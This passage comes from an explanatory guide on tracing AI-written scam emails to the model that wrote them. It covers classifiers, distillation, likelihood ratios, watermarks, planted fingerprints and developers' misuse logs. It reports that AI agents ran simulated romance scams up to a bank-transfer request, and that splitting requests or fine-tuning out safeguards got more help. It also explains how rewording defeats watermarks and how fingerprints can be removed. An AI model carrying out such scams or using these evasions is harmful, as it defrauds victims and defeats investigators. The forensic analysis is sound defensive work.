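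An investigator is therefore unlikely to identify one fine-tuned model among all that might exist. Two versions can differ so slightly that 60 emails aren't enough to tell them apart, and an investigator can't collect samples from a version that only its owner has. Identifying the model's family is more realistic. Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on the oldest of four versions from each of five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama) and tested it on texts of 90 to 220 words, not much longer than scam emails. Random guessing would identify the right family 20% of the time.

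| Texts in the test | Right family |
|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of text, familiar versions | 99.7% |
| New kinds of text, familiar versions | 98.0% |
| Familiar kinds of text, new versions | 84.3% |
| New kinds of text, new versions | 74.3% |

New model versions reduced attribution accuracy much more than new kinds of text, so an investigator should collect samples from recent releases before refining prompts. However, the true family was always on the candidate list, and the new versions were the developers' own releases. *PhantomHunter* (2025) aims to recognize AI text from privately fine-tuned models. It runs a text through several base models, records the probability each gives to every token, and trains a detector on features that base models share with their fine-tuned descendants. This approach also depends on similarities within a model family.

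### Which models fraudsters are likely to use

A candidate list limited to a few commercial chatbots could miss the true model, because fraudsters may use open-weight models instead. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) tested whether AI agents could run a romance scam from start to finish. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) reports that they gave 19 models ten runs each on simulated dating, social-networking and email services. In 21 runs, all using open-weight models, the agent got as far as emailing a request for a bank transfer with payment details.

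The simulated targets always complied, so the experiment measured whether a model was willing and able to carry out the scam, not how many real people would pay. Very small models couldn't manage it, and the leading commercial models' safeguards prevented it. Medium-sized open models cut the cost by more than 90% compared with human labor in scam centers. These are the models an investigator is most likely to leave off the candidate list, because they are less famous than ChatGPT and come in many altered versions.

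Dropping the closed models would still be a mistake, because Francis and colleagues did not try to get around the safeguards and criminals will. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that splitting a fraudulent request into harmless-looking ones got more help from models. It also found that open-weight models fine-tuned to remove safeguards were substantially more helpful than ordinary ones.

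C4ADS examined scam software that includes a role-play chatbot running on GPT-4, so at least one tool made for scammers uses a closed model. Much of the writing in a fraud doesn't look criminal. Any model will write a team page for an investment firm, and the operators in the invented case didn't have to mention that the firm was fake.

Large operations could give an investigator more evidence. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, a September 2026 news report, describes an operation documented by Anthropic in which more than 4,700 AI personas interacted with 25,000 people. If a model chose the personas' names, they would be a far better sample than the names on one team page. But if a program took them from a fixed list, they would be little help in identifying the model that wrote the messages.

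### How markers pass from one model to another

Even a complete list of families can mislead if a model from one family was trained on another's output. Ko and colleagues tested this on six models whose makers had disclosed training them on output from GPT, Claude or Gemini. ATLAS attributed between 63.3% and 93.6% of each model's texts to its teacher. The two trained on GPT output had different base models, Qwen and Llama, but ATLAS attributed most of both models' texts to GPT. In these cases, the teacher influenced the writing more than the base model did.

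The models with no disclosed teacher gave similar results. ATLAS attributed 93.8% of the texts by MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo and 84.7% of those by GLM 5.2 to Claude, and 90.6% of those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. It also linked Grok 4.7 and four other open-weight models mostly to GPT. These percentages are as high as those for the known students, but they don't prove distillation. ATLAS had only three families to choose from in this test, and models can also become similar by training on the same public text. Whatever the cause, a "Claude" result tells an investigator less, because it also fits several models that Anthropic didn't make.

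A default name can pass between models in the same way. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma, Llama and Qwen models that other researchers had fine-tuned on documents containing invented facts. Claude Sonnet had written the documents, and it repeatedly named the expert "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", whether the subject was baking or drug approval.

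To find out what the fine-tuned models had learned, Brzozowski and colleagues gave them an almost empty prompt, such as "The", without the usual chat formatting. They then scored each possible next token by squaring its probability under the fine-tuned model and dividing by its probability under the base model. A token with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01 scores 1, while one with a probability of 0.20 under both scores only 0.2. The method thus favors whatever fine-tuning made more likely. It recovered many of the invented facts, and also Dr. Rodriguez:

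| Subject of the documents | Training documents that name her | Model outputs that name her |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Comments in program code | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas abortion vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

The baking result is odd because hardly any of the documents named her. It means a name's frequency in the training data doesn't reliably predict its frequency in the output. The scoring also deliberately exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning, so we can't tell from the table how often a scammer's Llama would produce the name in normal use. But the table shows that a Claude name can end up in a Llama, Gemma or Qwen model. If operators fine-tuned Llama on sales emails written by Claude, a "Dr. Elena Vasquez" on their website could come from Llama.

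Police could use the same method after an arrest. If they found a fine-tuned model on a suspect's computer and could identify its base model, they could look for scam scripts or invented staff that the fine-tuned model had learned. They would need the output probabilities of both models, which are easy to get if the models are open-weight.

Names can also spread through the web, because any developer that collects web pages may train on pages containing them. Brzozowski and Chung collected 816 pages containing Elara Voss and 714 pages in their search for Gemini's favorite pair, Aris Thorne and Lena Petrova. I expect such pages to have little effect for now, because even 2,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each would make up less than a millionth of a three-trillion-token collection like Dolma. The fine-tuning documents that named Dr. Rodriguez were a much more concentrated source.

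### Building a list that includes relatives

An investigator should start the list with the main model families and then add the models that resemble them. In the invented case, the names point to Claude, so the investigator should add recent versions of Kimi, GLM and MiniMax. The list should also include the main open-weight models and their most downloaded uncensored versions, as Recorded Future did when it looked for the likely models behind CopyCop.

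The investigator can next test what the method does when the true model is missing from the candidate list. This means removing Kimi K3 from the classifier's training data, then giving the classifier sets of 60 emails that Kimi K3 wrote. If it confidently attributes nearly all of the sets to Claude, then the same result for the real emails can't rule out some other relative of Claude unknown to the investigator. Repeating the test for each candidate shows which missing models the method would detect.

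The investigator also needs to set the threshold below which an email counts as "unknown". If the classifier accepts 95% of the emails that each candidate wrote, and the true model is on the list, it should reject about three of 60 fraud emails. If it rejects 25, either the true model is missing or the operators' prompts and edits differ too much from those behind the investigator's samples. The investigator can test the second explanation by generating new emails from the known candidates with very different prompts. If the classifier still rejects only about three in 60, a missing model becomes more likely.

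Two kinds of evidence sometimes point to different model families. If the names suggest Claude, but the emails are about as probable under Llama as emails Llama wrote, the operators may be using a Llama model that somebody trained on Claude's output.

When the investigator can't tell the candidates apart, the finding should name the group. In the invented case, it might be "Claude, or a model that writes like it, such as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3". If several altered versions of Llama 3 fit equally well, the evidence supports only "a model derived from Llama 3".

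## Working out how much a match is worth

The team page in the invented case points to Claude, but the candidate list also includes models that write like Claude. The investigator now has to decide how strongly the two names favor Claude over the other candidates.

### Turning a ratio into a probability

The calculation needs a starting point, the probability that Claude was the source before anyone looked at the names. Suppose the investigator puts it at 20%, based on reports of which models fraudsters use. Bayes' rule works with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The rule is:

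odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a probability, the investigator divides them by one plus themselves, so odds of 3 become 3/4, or 75%.

*Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) proposes a method for deciding whether two texts have the same author. The paper leaves the starting odds to the court and makes the analyst responsible only for the ratio. An investigator choosing which company to contact has to supply both.

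*Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) describes the top of the ratio as measuring similarity and the bottom as measuring typicality. Here, similarity is how often Claude produces the pair Vasquez and Chen, and typicality is how often the pair would appear on a team page that Claude had no part in. Both affect the ratio equally, but it is easy to measure similarity carefully and only guess typicality.

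### What thirty answers can establish

The numerator of the ratio comes from probes by Brzozowski and Chung, in which Claude Sonnet 4 produced both names in 7 of 30 answers (23%) to prompts that asked for two people. They published no rate for the pair in other model families, so suppose the investigator sends the same prompts to a rival model and never sees the pair in 30 answers. Treating the rival's rate as zero would make the ratio infinite, which 30 answers can't justify.

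If the rival's true rate is *p*, the chance of not seeing the pair in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 30 answers, the bound is 9.5%, and for large *n* it is close to 3/*n*.

Using 9.5% as the rival's rate gives a ratio of 0.233 / 0.095, or about 2.5. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.61, so the probability that Claude was the source rises from 20% to only 38%. If the pair doesn't appear in 3,000 of the rival's answers either, the upper bound on the rival's rate falls to 0.1%, the ratio rises to about 230, and the probability becomes 98%. The team page is the same in both calculations, and the probability changes only because the investigator has learned more about the rival.

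The upper bound is a cautious choice, and after 30 answers it gives a probability of 38%. The add-one rule that Yan and colleagues used for chatbots is also reasonable, and it would estimate the rates as 8/32 and 1/32, which gives a ratio of 8 and a probability of 67%. After 3,000 answers from the rival, the upper bound gives 98% and the add-one rule gives 99.5%, so the choice hardly matters.

Claude's rate is uncertain too. Sonnet 4 produced the pair in 7 of 30 answers, which is compatible with a true rate of 12% to 41%. It also produced the pair more often than any other version. Across all nine Claude versions in the study, the pair appeared in 26 of 270 answers, or 9.6%. An investigator who thinks the operators were equally likely to have used any of the nine should use this average, which lowers the ratio from 230 to about 96. If the site went up in early September 2025, only three of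 the nine versions existed then, and their average is 19%.

### The operators' prompt

These figures apply only if the operators' prompt resembled the investigator's. Sonnet 4 produced the name Marcus Chen in 30% of its answers when asked for two people and in none when asked for one. A rival model could also produce the name often when given a prompt that the investigator never thought of.

Sending the same prompts more often doesn't solve this. If the 3,000 answers came from 100 prompts run 30 times each, and none of those prompts drew out the pair, up to 3% of similar prompts could still make the rival produce it at Sonnet 4's rate. At 3%, the rival's average rate would be about 0.7%, and the ratio would be about 33 instead of 230. It is better to write 3,000 different prompts, perhaps with a model's help, and run each once.

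### How copying limits the ratio

The operators may have copied the names from an existing team page instead of using a model to invent them. Brzozowski and Chung found the pair on hundreds of web pages. Suppose that one in 1,000 scam sites made with other models carries the pair because somebody copied it. Nobody has measured this rate, so the figure is a guess.

The bottom of the ratio then can't fall below 0.1%, so the ratio can't exceed 0.233 / 0.001, or about 230, however many answers the investigator collects. After 3,000 answers, the bottom is 0.2% (the rival's 0.1% plus the 0.1% from copying), and the ratio is about 117. More probing could at most double the ratio, raising the probability from 97% to 98%, so the investigator would do better to check how often the pair appears on other scam sites.

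The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions and on the starting probability. A starting probability of 5% might be appropriate if most fraudsters use open-weight models.

| Assumptions | Likelihood ratio | Probability of Claude, starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival: 0 of 30, no copying | 2.5 | 11% | 38% |
| Rival: 0 of 3,000, no copying | 230 | 92% | 98% |
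| Rival: 0 of 3,000, copying on 1 site in 1,000 | 117 | 86% | 97% |
| The same, but Claude version unknown | 48 | 72% | 92% |
| Rival: 0 of 3,000, copying on 1 site in 100 | 21 | 53% | 84% |

The bottom of the ratio should be an average over all the rival models, weighted by how likely each was before the names were considered. Suppose Kimi K3 gets a tenth of the weight and produces the pair in 10% of its answers, perhaps because it learned the names from Claude. That adds one percentage point to the bottom and reduces the ratio from 117 to about 20. A single close relative of Claude can therefore matter more than all the unrelated models together, so the investigator should probe the relatives first.

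### What a classifier's answer is worth

A classifier's answer needs the same treatment. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 texts, 400 come from three large developers and 600 from smaller ones. A classifier names the right developer for 98% of the first group and 35% of the second, so it gets 392 and 210 texts right and the other 398 wrong. If every wrong answer is one of the three large developers, the classifier names them 790 times and is right 392 times. When it names one of them, it is therefore wrong about half the time, even though it recognizes nearly all of their texts.

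Real errors are only slightly more spread out. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 failed to identify the developer of about 1,020 texts by smaller developers, and it attributed only about 150 of these to another small developer. When it named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, it was right between 53% and 56% of the time.

This figure applies only to the test's mix of models, so the rates for each source are more useful. Fable 5.2 answered "Anthropic" for 297 of 299 texts by Claude (99.3%), none of the 674 by OpenAI and Google models, and 290 of the 1,569 by smaller developers' models (18.5%). An investigator can multiply these rates by a guess at how often fraudsters use each source. If 20% of the texts came from Claude and 30% from smaller developers' models, for instance, correct "Anthropic" answers would make up 0.20 × 0.993, or 19.9%, of all texts, and wrong ones 0.30 ×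 0.185, or 5.5%. An "Anthropic" answer would then be right 78% of the time.

| Assumed sources of fraud texts | How often "Anthropic" is right |
|---|---|
| 20% Claude, 50% OpenAI and Google, 30% smaller developers | 78% |
| 20% Claude, 10% OpenAI and Google, 70% smaller developers | 61% |
| 5% Claude, 25% OpenAI and Google, 70% smaller developers | 28% |
| 20% Claude, 60% OpenAI and Google, 20% Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 | at most 53% |

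The last row is lower than the first, although it has fewer texts from smaller developers, because Fable 5.2 attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude.

These rates come mostly from long texts. Ko and colleagues used shorter ones. On texts from new model versions, ATLAS attributed 13.7% of GPT's and 32.5% of Gemini's to Claude. When the kind of text was also new, the shares rose to 24.2% and 52.5%. Even if ATLAS recognized every Claude text under those conditions, the answer "Claude" would have a likelihood ratio of at most 4.1 against GPT and 1.9 against Gemini. So on short and unfamiliar texts, a classifier's answer may be worth little more than the names after 30 probes.

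### Why the ratios can't simply be multiplied

An investigator with a ratio of 117 from the names and 4 from a style classifier can multiply them to get 468 only if the two pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. If the operators used a Llama model that somebody had trained on Claude's output, the training could have passed on both the names and the style. Once the names have appeared, the style then adds very little evidence against that explanation.

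Multiplying the separate ratios can cause a large error even with two names. In the probes for two people, Sonnet 4 produced Vasquez 60% of the time, Chen 30%, and both 23.3%. Suppose a rival produces each name in 5% of its answers and both in 4%. The separate ratios are 12 and 6, which multiply to 72, but the correct ratio for the pair is 0.233 / 0.04, or about 6. Nearly all of this error comes from the dependence between the names in the rival's answers, so measuring how often Claude produces them together would not have revealed it. The investigator also needs the rival's rate for the pair, and for any other markers that probably appear together.

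The words within a text depend on each other too. In *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) study a method for deciding whether one person wrote two texts, and warn that long or very repetitive texts can make the evidence look stronger than it is. They propose two corrections to the score, one for the text's length and one for how much unique material it contains relative to its size. They tested both on 15 collections of writing, including emails, text messages and reviews. The uniqueness correction beat the standard way of adjusting scores in about 45% of tests and came within 5% of it in more than half of the others.

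A related problem is that a few unusual tokens can decide the result. In a scam email, such a token might be a product name that the operator pasted into the prompt. Ko and colleagues limit how much any single token can count against a model family. In a version of ATLAS trained on less data, this raised accuracy on new model versions from 78.2% to 82.8%.

### Searching for many markers

The calculation for Vasquez and Chen assumes the investigator chose the pair in advance as a marker. Investigators often compare hundreds of names and phrases instead and keep the ones that match, which produces false markers by chance.

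Suppose two models each use the same 500 phrases, each phrase in 5% of their answers, and the investigator collects 30 answers from each model. A given phrase has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in at least five of model A's answers and none of model B's. With 500 phrases, one or two will probably look like strong markers of A, and about as many like strong markers of B. If one of A's apparent markers also appears in the fraud emails, the investigator may calculate a large ratio for a phrase that both models use equally often.

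The remedy is to look for markers in one set of answers and measure their rates in a new set, where a false marker will appear about equally often for both models. The investigator should also record every marker whose rates still differ, including those absent from the fraud text. A missing Claude marker is evidence against Claude being the source, so leaving it out would inflate the total.

Adding candidate models also raises the risk of a chance match. With 50 models and 30 answers each, some model will come close to the fraud text by luck, and its developer will receive an unfounded request. Running new probes on the few closest candidates takes little extra work and can catch these false matches.

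### Checking the method on known cases

A method can rank candidates correctly and still report ratios that are far too large. Barlow and colleagues use weather forecasts to explain the problem. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. If it rains on only 60% of those days, the forecasts are too confident, even if it rains more often on days with higher forecasts.

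The usual correction fits a straight line to cases with known answers. If *x* is the logarithm of the method's raw ratio, the corrected logarithm is α + β*x*, where logistic regression finds the best-fitting α and β. For example, the calculation with open-weight models gave a log ratio of 400 for the 60 emails. If tests on emails from known models gave an α of 0 and a β of 0.01, the corrected log ratio would be 4, which is a ratio of about 55.

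The number of test cases also limits how large a ratio the investigator can defend. Suppose the investigator generates 200 sets of 60 emails with rival models, and none of them looks as much like Claude's writing as the real emails do. By the same bound as before, the true rate of such matches could still be 1.5%, so the ratio can't safely exceed about 67. A larger ratio would depend on extrapolating a fitted curve beyond the data.

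After the correction, the investigator needs to test the ratios on further cases that weren't used in the fitting. Forensic researchers score such tests with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, where lower is better. In a test of whether Claude wrote a text, each text that Claude did write gets a penalty of log₂(1 + 1/ratio), and each text that it didn't write gets a penalty of log₂(1 + ratio). The score is the average of the two groups' average penalties. A ratio of 100 in favor of Claude gets a penalty of 0.01 if Claude wrote the text and 6.7 if it didn't, so a few confident mistakes can raise the score sharply. A method that always reports a ratio of 1 gives no information and scores 1, so any method that scores higher is worse than having no method. According to Barlow and colleagues, there is no agreement on how far below 1 a good score should be.

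The test cases should resemble the real one, though Barlow and colleagues note that nobody has defined how closely. They also found that different ways of choosing comparison texts written by other authors give systematically different ratios. For AI-generated text, the choice of rival models therefore affects both the calibration and the original comparison. An investigator who calibrates only against GPT and Gemini will get ratios that are too large if the real rival is Kimi K3.

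The held-out cases should include whole groups of prompts, not just single prompts. When Modarres and colleagues left out each of their four prompt collections in turn, their classifier's accuracy ranged from 68% to 84%. Żatuchin found that a classifier's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points under familiar conditions, 4.2 on groups of questions left out of training, and 9.6 when the classifier moved between gift recommendations and questions about leading brands. These gaps aren't alarming, but the operators' setup could differ from the investigator's by more than Żatuchin's question types differed from each other.

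A frontier model's stated confidence needs particularly careful interpretation. Desai and colleagues asked each model how confident it was in the exact model it named, so the answers are a poor measure of whether it named the right developer. Fable 5.2 gave a confidence between 30% and 40% for 192 texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but named the right developer for 190 of them.

### How much more emails help

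If the 60 emails were independent, a ratio of 1.2 per email would multiply to about 56,000. But emails from one prompt and one model setting are not independent, so together they are much weaker evidence than that.

Under a standard formula, *n* related emails carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the emails' scores. If ρ is 0.1, 60 emails are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of emails is worth more than ten. If ρ is 0.5, the 60 emails are worth about two. The investigator can estimate ρ by generating several sets of emails, each from its own prompt, and checking how much more alike the scores are within a set than between sets.

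Some errors persist even with more samples. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models from the sequences of whole numbers they produce, tested 51 model labels and named the right one for 701 of 756 single answers. It mistook Gemini 3.7 Flash for Gemini 3.8 Flash 57% of the time with one answer and 78% with five combined, and GPT-6.1 Sol for GPT-6 Astra 42% of the time with one answer and 36% with five. Both errors confuse models in the same family, so neither would send a request to the wrong company.

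Żatuchin's results include a similar failure between model families. He trained a classifier to tell GPT-5.2 from Gemini 3 Flash using summaries of many answers, with features such as the number of brands named. After training on questions about leading brands, it got all 22 groups of gift recommendations wrong, with an average confidence of 76%. The likely reason is that the difference in brand counts reversed. Gemini named more brands than GPT in gift recommendations (8.4 per answer against 0.9) but fewer in answers about leading brands (3.0 against 3.9). Each group pooled at least ten answers, and pooling more would not have helped.

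Texts that the operators produced separately are therefore stronger evidence than more emails from the same campaign. If a shared bank account links the operators to a second site, that site's team page may be a new sample of the names the model tends to generate. Finding the same two names on both pages would add little, because the operators could have copied the page. A different pair that Claude also tends to generate would add much more, provided the investigator also measures how often the rival models produce that pair.

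## Asking the model's maker for watermarks, planted fingerprints and logs

Even with a very large likelihood ratio in favor of Claude, the investigator in the invented case would not know who sent the emails. Anthropic may be able to find out, because it may hold the customer's prompts, login addresses and payment details. A developer can also check a text for its own watermark, try a secret fingerprint on a suspected copy of its model, or run the training-order test, which requires records that outsiders usually lack.

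Requests follow the order of the candidate list. If Claude is well ahead of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on that list, the first request goes to Anthropic and the next ones to Moonshot and Zhipu.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to generated text on purpose and can detect with a secret key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known scheme in 2023. A simple version works like this:

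1. Before the model picks a token, the software combines the key with the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary randomly into two halves, one of which it labels green.
2. It multiplies the probability of every green token by a fixed factor, say three, and rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.
3. It draws a token as usual, then makes a new split for the next one.
4. To test a text later, anyone with the key can recreate the split at each position and count the green tokens.

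In text written without the key, about half of the tokens will be green by chance. If a text has *T* tokens and *G* of them are green, the score is *z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2), the number of standard deviations by which *G* exceeds *T*/2. An email of 130 tokens with 85 green ones scores 3.5. About one in several thousand unmarked emails would score that high by chance.

The number of tokens needed depends heavily on how strong the bias is. The table shows how long a text must be, on average, to reach a score of 4. About one in 30,000 unmarked texts would reach that score by chance.

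| Share of green tokens | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 1,600 |
| 60% | 400 |
| 65% | about 180 |
| 70% | 100 |
| 75% | 64 |

When the model has a free choice, tripling the green probabilities makes 75% of the tokens green. But if one token has a probability of 99% and is not green, tripling the others' probabilities only lowers it to 97%. Predictable wording therefore carries almost no watermark, and a scam email with a stock greeting and a risk notice contains a lot of it.

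Edits weaken the mark further. Replacing a token affects the test at that position and at the next one, whose split depended on it. If an operator replaced a tenth of the tokens in a text that was 65% green, the green share would fall to about 62%. One 130-token email would then score 2.7, but all 60 emails together, with 8,000 tokens, would score about 21. The detector should count each repeated pair of tokens only once, since the same pair always gives the same result.

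Paraphrasing the email with another model, or translating it, replaces nearly all the tokens and so removes the watermark. Since scam software often includes a translator, many fraud emails would probably fail the watermark test even if a watermarking model wrote the first draft.

Normally only the developer can run the watermark test, because it needs the key. A public detector would help investigators, but fraudsters could also use it to check and edit each email until it passed. A positive result would be good evidence that the text came from that developer's system, but it wouldn't show whether the model had invented the content or only polished a person's draft. Liu and colleagues also include forged marks among the attacks a scheme has to withstand.

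### Which text has to carry a mark

Google announced in 2024 that text from the Gemini app and website would carry its SynthID watermark. SynthID differs slightly from the scheme above in that it draws several candidate tokens and uses the key to choose among them in a knockout tournament. Google warned that detection becomes much less reliable when somebody thoroughly rewrites or translates the text. The announcement covered only the app and website, so text obtained through Google's programming interface may not carry the watermark. OpenAI said the same year that it had built a text watermark but had not released it, partly because rewording the text with another model defeats it.

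Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way as artificially generated. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems placed on the market on or after 2 August 2026 must comply from that date, and older systems by 2 December 2026. An email from October 2026 may therefore legally lack a mark if the fraudsters used a model released that spring. The law firm Cobalt adds that content already in circulation before 2 August needs no retroactive mark. These dates are easy to confuse with the one for the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which the AI Omnibus postponed to 2 December 2027, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains.

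The duty has limited use for attribution because a provider has to reveal only that a machine generated the text. A mark that depends on a developer's own key would also identify the developer, but the law doesn't require that kind of mark. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary, and its commitments on marking apply only "as far as technically feasible".

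The law firm PLMJ lists the measures that signatories to the code may adopt, including digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, with logging and fingerprinting as complements. Metadata is attached to a file, so it is lost when an operator copies a paragraph from a chat window into an email. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI Generated Content* reports that an earlier draft let providers rely on logging or fingerprinting where neither metadata nor watermarks were reliable, and gave text as the example. If developers do this, an investigator will find no identifying mark in the email and will have to ask the company to check its records.

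### Planted fingerprints

A planted fingerprint is a secret prompt-and-response pair that a developer trains into a model, such as a meaningless string of characters with a particular odd sentence as the response. An unrelated model would almost never give that response, so getting it from a suspected model is strong evidence that the model derives from the developer's.

The names for these checks vary between sources. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers have called the same trigger-and-response technique both "instructional fingerprinting" and "backdoor watermarking". Their own paper uses "fingerprint" only for traits that a model has without anybody adding them. In the EU code, "fingerprint" seems to mean a digest of each output that the provider stores for later comparison. An investigator who writes to a company should describe the check they want instead of relying on its name.

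Planted fingerprints don't help with the 60 emails, because checking for a fingerprint requires sending its trigger to the model and reading the reply. They could help with a live scam chatbot, although a system prompt or a scripted reply might interfere. They would be most useful after an arrest, when police have a copy of the model and can send it as many triggers as the developer is willing to reveal.

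The fingerprint must also have survived whatever the operators did to the model. Liu and colleagues list fine-tuning, distillation, merging with other models and quantization, which stores the parameters with less precision to save memory. Xu and colleagues, whose 2024 work they cite, fingerprinted 11 models and reported that the pairs survived later fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning is a mild test, however, because the new training examples are unlikely to include the trigger. Someone who suspects a fingerprint can train the model specifically to forget it, or filter out strange prompts before they reach the model. Distillation is probably worse, since the student model is trained on ordinary answers, which may never include the secret one. A developer can reduce these risks somewhat by planting many pairs. Even 20 working pairs out of 100 would be ample evidence, because an unrelated model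 should give the secret answer to none of them.

### Searching the logs

The most direct check is to compare the emails with the developer's records of text its models have produced. An exact search will find an email that the operators sent unchanged. To find edited emails, the developer can split each one into overlapping eight-word sequences and search its records for any of them. A 100-word email has 93 sequences. Changing four words alters at most 32 of them, so at least 61 can still match, but changing every eighth word leaves no matches. A few matches could be coincidence, especially in stock phrases, but long shared passages of less formulaic wording are very hard to explain that way.

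Anthropic has done this matching in reverse, starting from its own logs. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a review of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes four people who used Claude to write for Russian state media. Anthropic found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's text exactly, and a Telegram post with about 2,000 views. Some headlines in the news agency RIA Novosti differed slightly from what Claude had written. Anthropic could not say what share of the outlets' output had passed through Claude.

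In the invented case, the eleven customers' replies are better to search for than the emails they received. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that scammers often pasted in their targets' messages and asked the model to continue the conversation in character. The customers presumably kept their replies. If one of them wrote three sentences about a daughter's wedding, and those sentences appear in a prompt, the match holds however much the model's answer was reworded or translated. The site's domain name and the receiving bank account number are also worth searching for, but the names Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen are not, because models produce them for thousands of innocent users.

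Several things can prevent a match even when the developer's model wrote the emails:

- The company may have deleted the records. Eleven victims may take months to come forward, so the investigator should ask early.
- Some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no content. Anthropic describes a research platform that used such a service to hide what its users were asking.
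- Resellers pass many people's requests through one account. Anthropic found one account that had served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A match there would identify the reseller, who may or may not know its customers.

A negative answer is evidence against the model, but its strength depends on the company's records. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 60% chance that Claude wrote the emails, and that a search of Anthropic's records would find them 70% of the time if it had. If Anthropic finds nothing, the probability falls to 31%. If deletions and resellers mean that the search would succeed just 20% of the time, it falls only to 55%. The investigator should ask the company which products and dates it searched, because "no match" means little without that information.

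### How developers connect accounts with operations

Developers' own reports give the best picture of what their records contain. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts that was probably based in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city with many reported scam compounds. The users ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated police. They invented investment experts, forged stock-purchase confirmations and translated messages to victims. Some users recorded workers' debts and fines, which suggests forced labor.

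The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI does not report that anyone had identified ChatGPT from the wording of the messages. OpenAI then relied on what the users had typed, which suggested that they may have contacted hundreds of targets. Some chats mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses. It shared identifying details with other companies and the authorities but published no list of domains, phone numbers or accounts, so a bank that suspects one of its cases belongs to the Poipet network has to ask OpenAI.

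In the 2025 report, OpenAI saw both the sending and receiving sides of a scam, which is rare. It banned an operation that used ChatGPT to write text messages to American phone numbers, and one of those messages reached an OpenAI investigator. The investigator also received messages from a WhatsApp group in which an "expert" and several keen investors discussed trading. The scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one block, so a style classifier that treated each account as a separate author would have been badly misled. Another Cambodian network used ChatGPT to write detailed biographies of fake investment experts and employees, much like the team page in the invented case. Some operators also told the model to remove em-dashes, so their absence is poor evidence that a text didn't come from ChatGPT.

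OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers two political campaigns. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, summarizes the clues to the users' locations. The Russian group mostly wrote its prompts in Russian, and the Iranian group in Persian. Both appeared to connect from their home countries through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI did not name the organization behind the Iranian campaign, and said only that evidence suggested a link between the Russian campaign and Politology, a successor to the Wagner Group's influence operations.

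The Russian campaign shows the risk of relying on text. It ran a fake research center that published mostly original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Attribution tests would have correctly identified that material as human writing and missed the operation. The accounts exposed it, because the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. These reports were not entirely reliable because, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators sometimes took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

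Outsiders could check part of the Iranian case. OpenAI counted nearly 100 articles under seven invented bylines but did not name the publications. NPR identified two of them, Daily Kos and the Middle East Monitor, and reported NBC News's finding that the Middle East Monitor had published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. This confirms that the articles existed, but not that ChatGPT had polished them, because the chats remain with OpenAI.

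Anthropic publishes more details that other researchers can investigate. It traced about 70 fake news sites to one Claude account and to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites shared a deployment identifier, and on September 11, 2025 they posted nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. Anthropic lists sample domains and the matching X accounts, so others can examine the sites' common infrastructure. Readers still have to take Anthropic's word for the link to the Claude account.

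Anthropic also says that it loses visibility once an operation is live. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fabricated news for livestreams. Anthropic found similar videos on several channels but could not identify the channels that had carried all of the output. Because an investigator has the published text and the developer has the prompts, there is good reason to send the developer the text even when the attribution is shaky. Anthropic began its case against a Russian operative in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner.

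Its account of the dating apps with thousands of AI personas describes how Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, while a small model from another company suggested replies for the real people the operators had hired. A victim who chatted with several profiles might therefore have messages from two model families and several humans.

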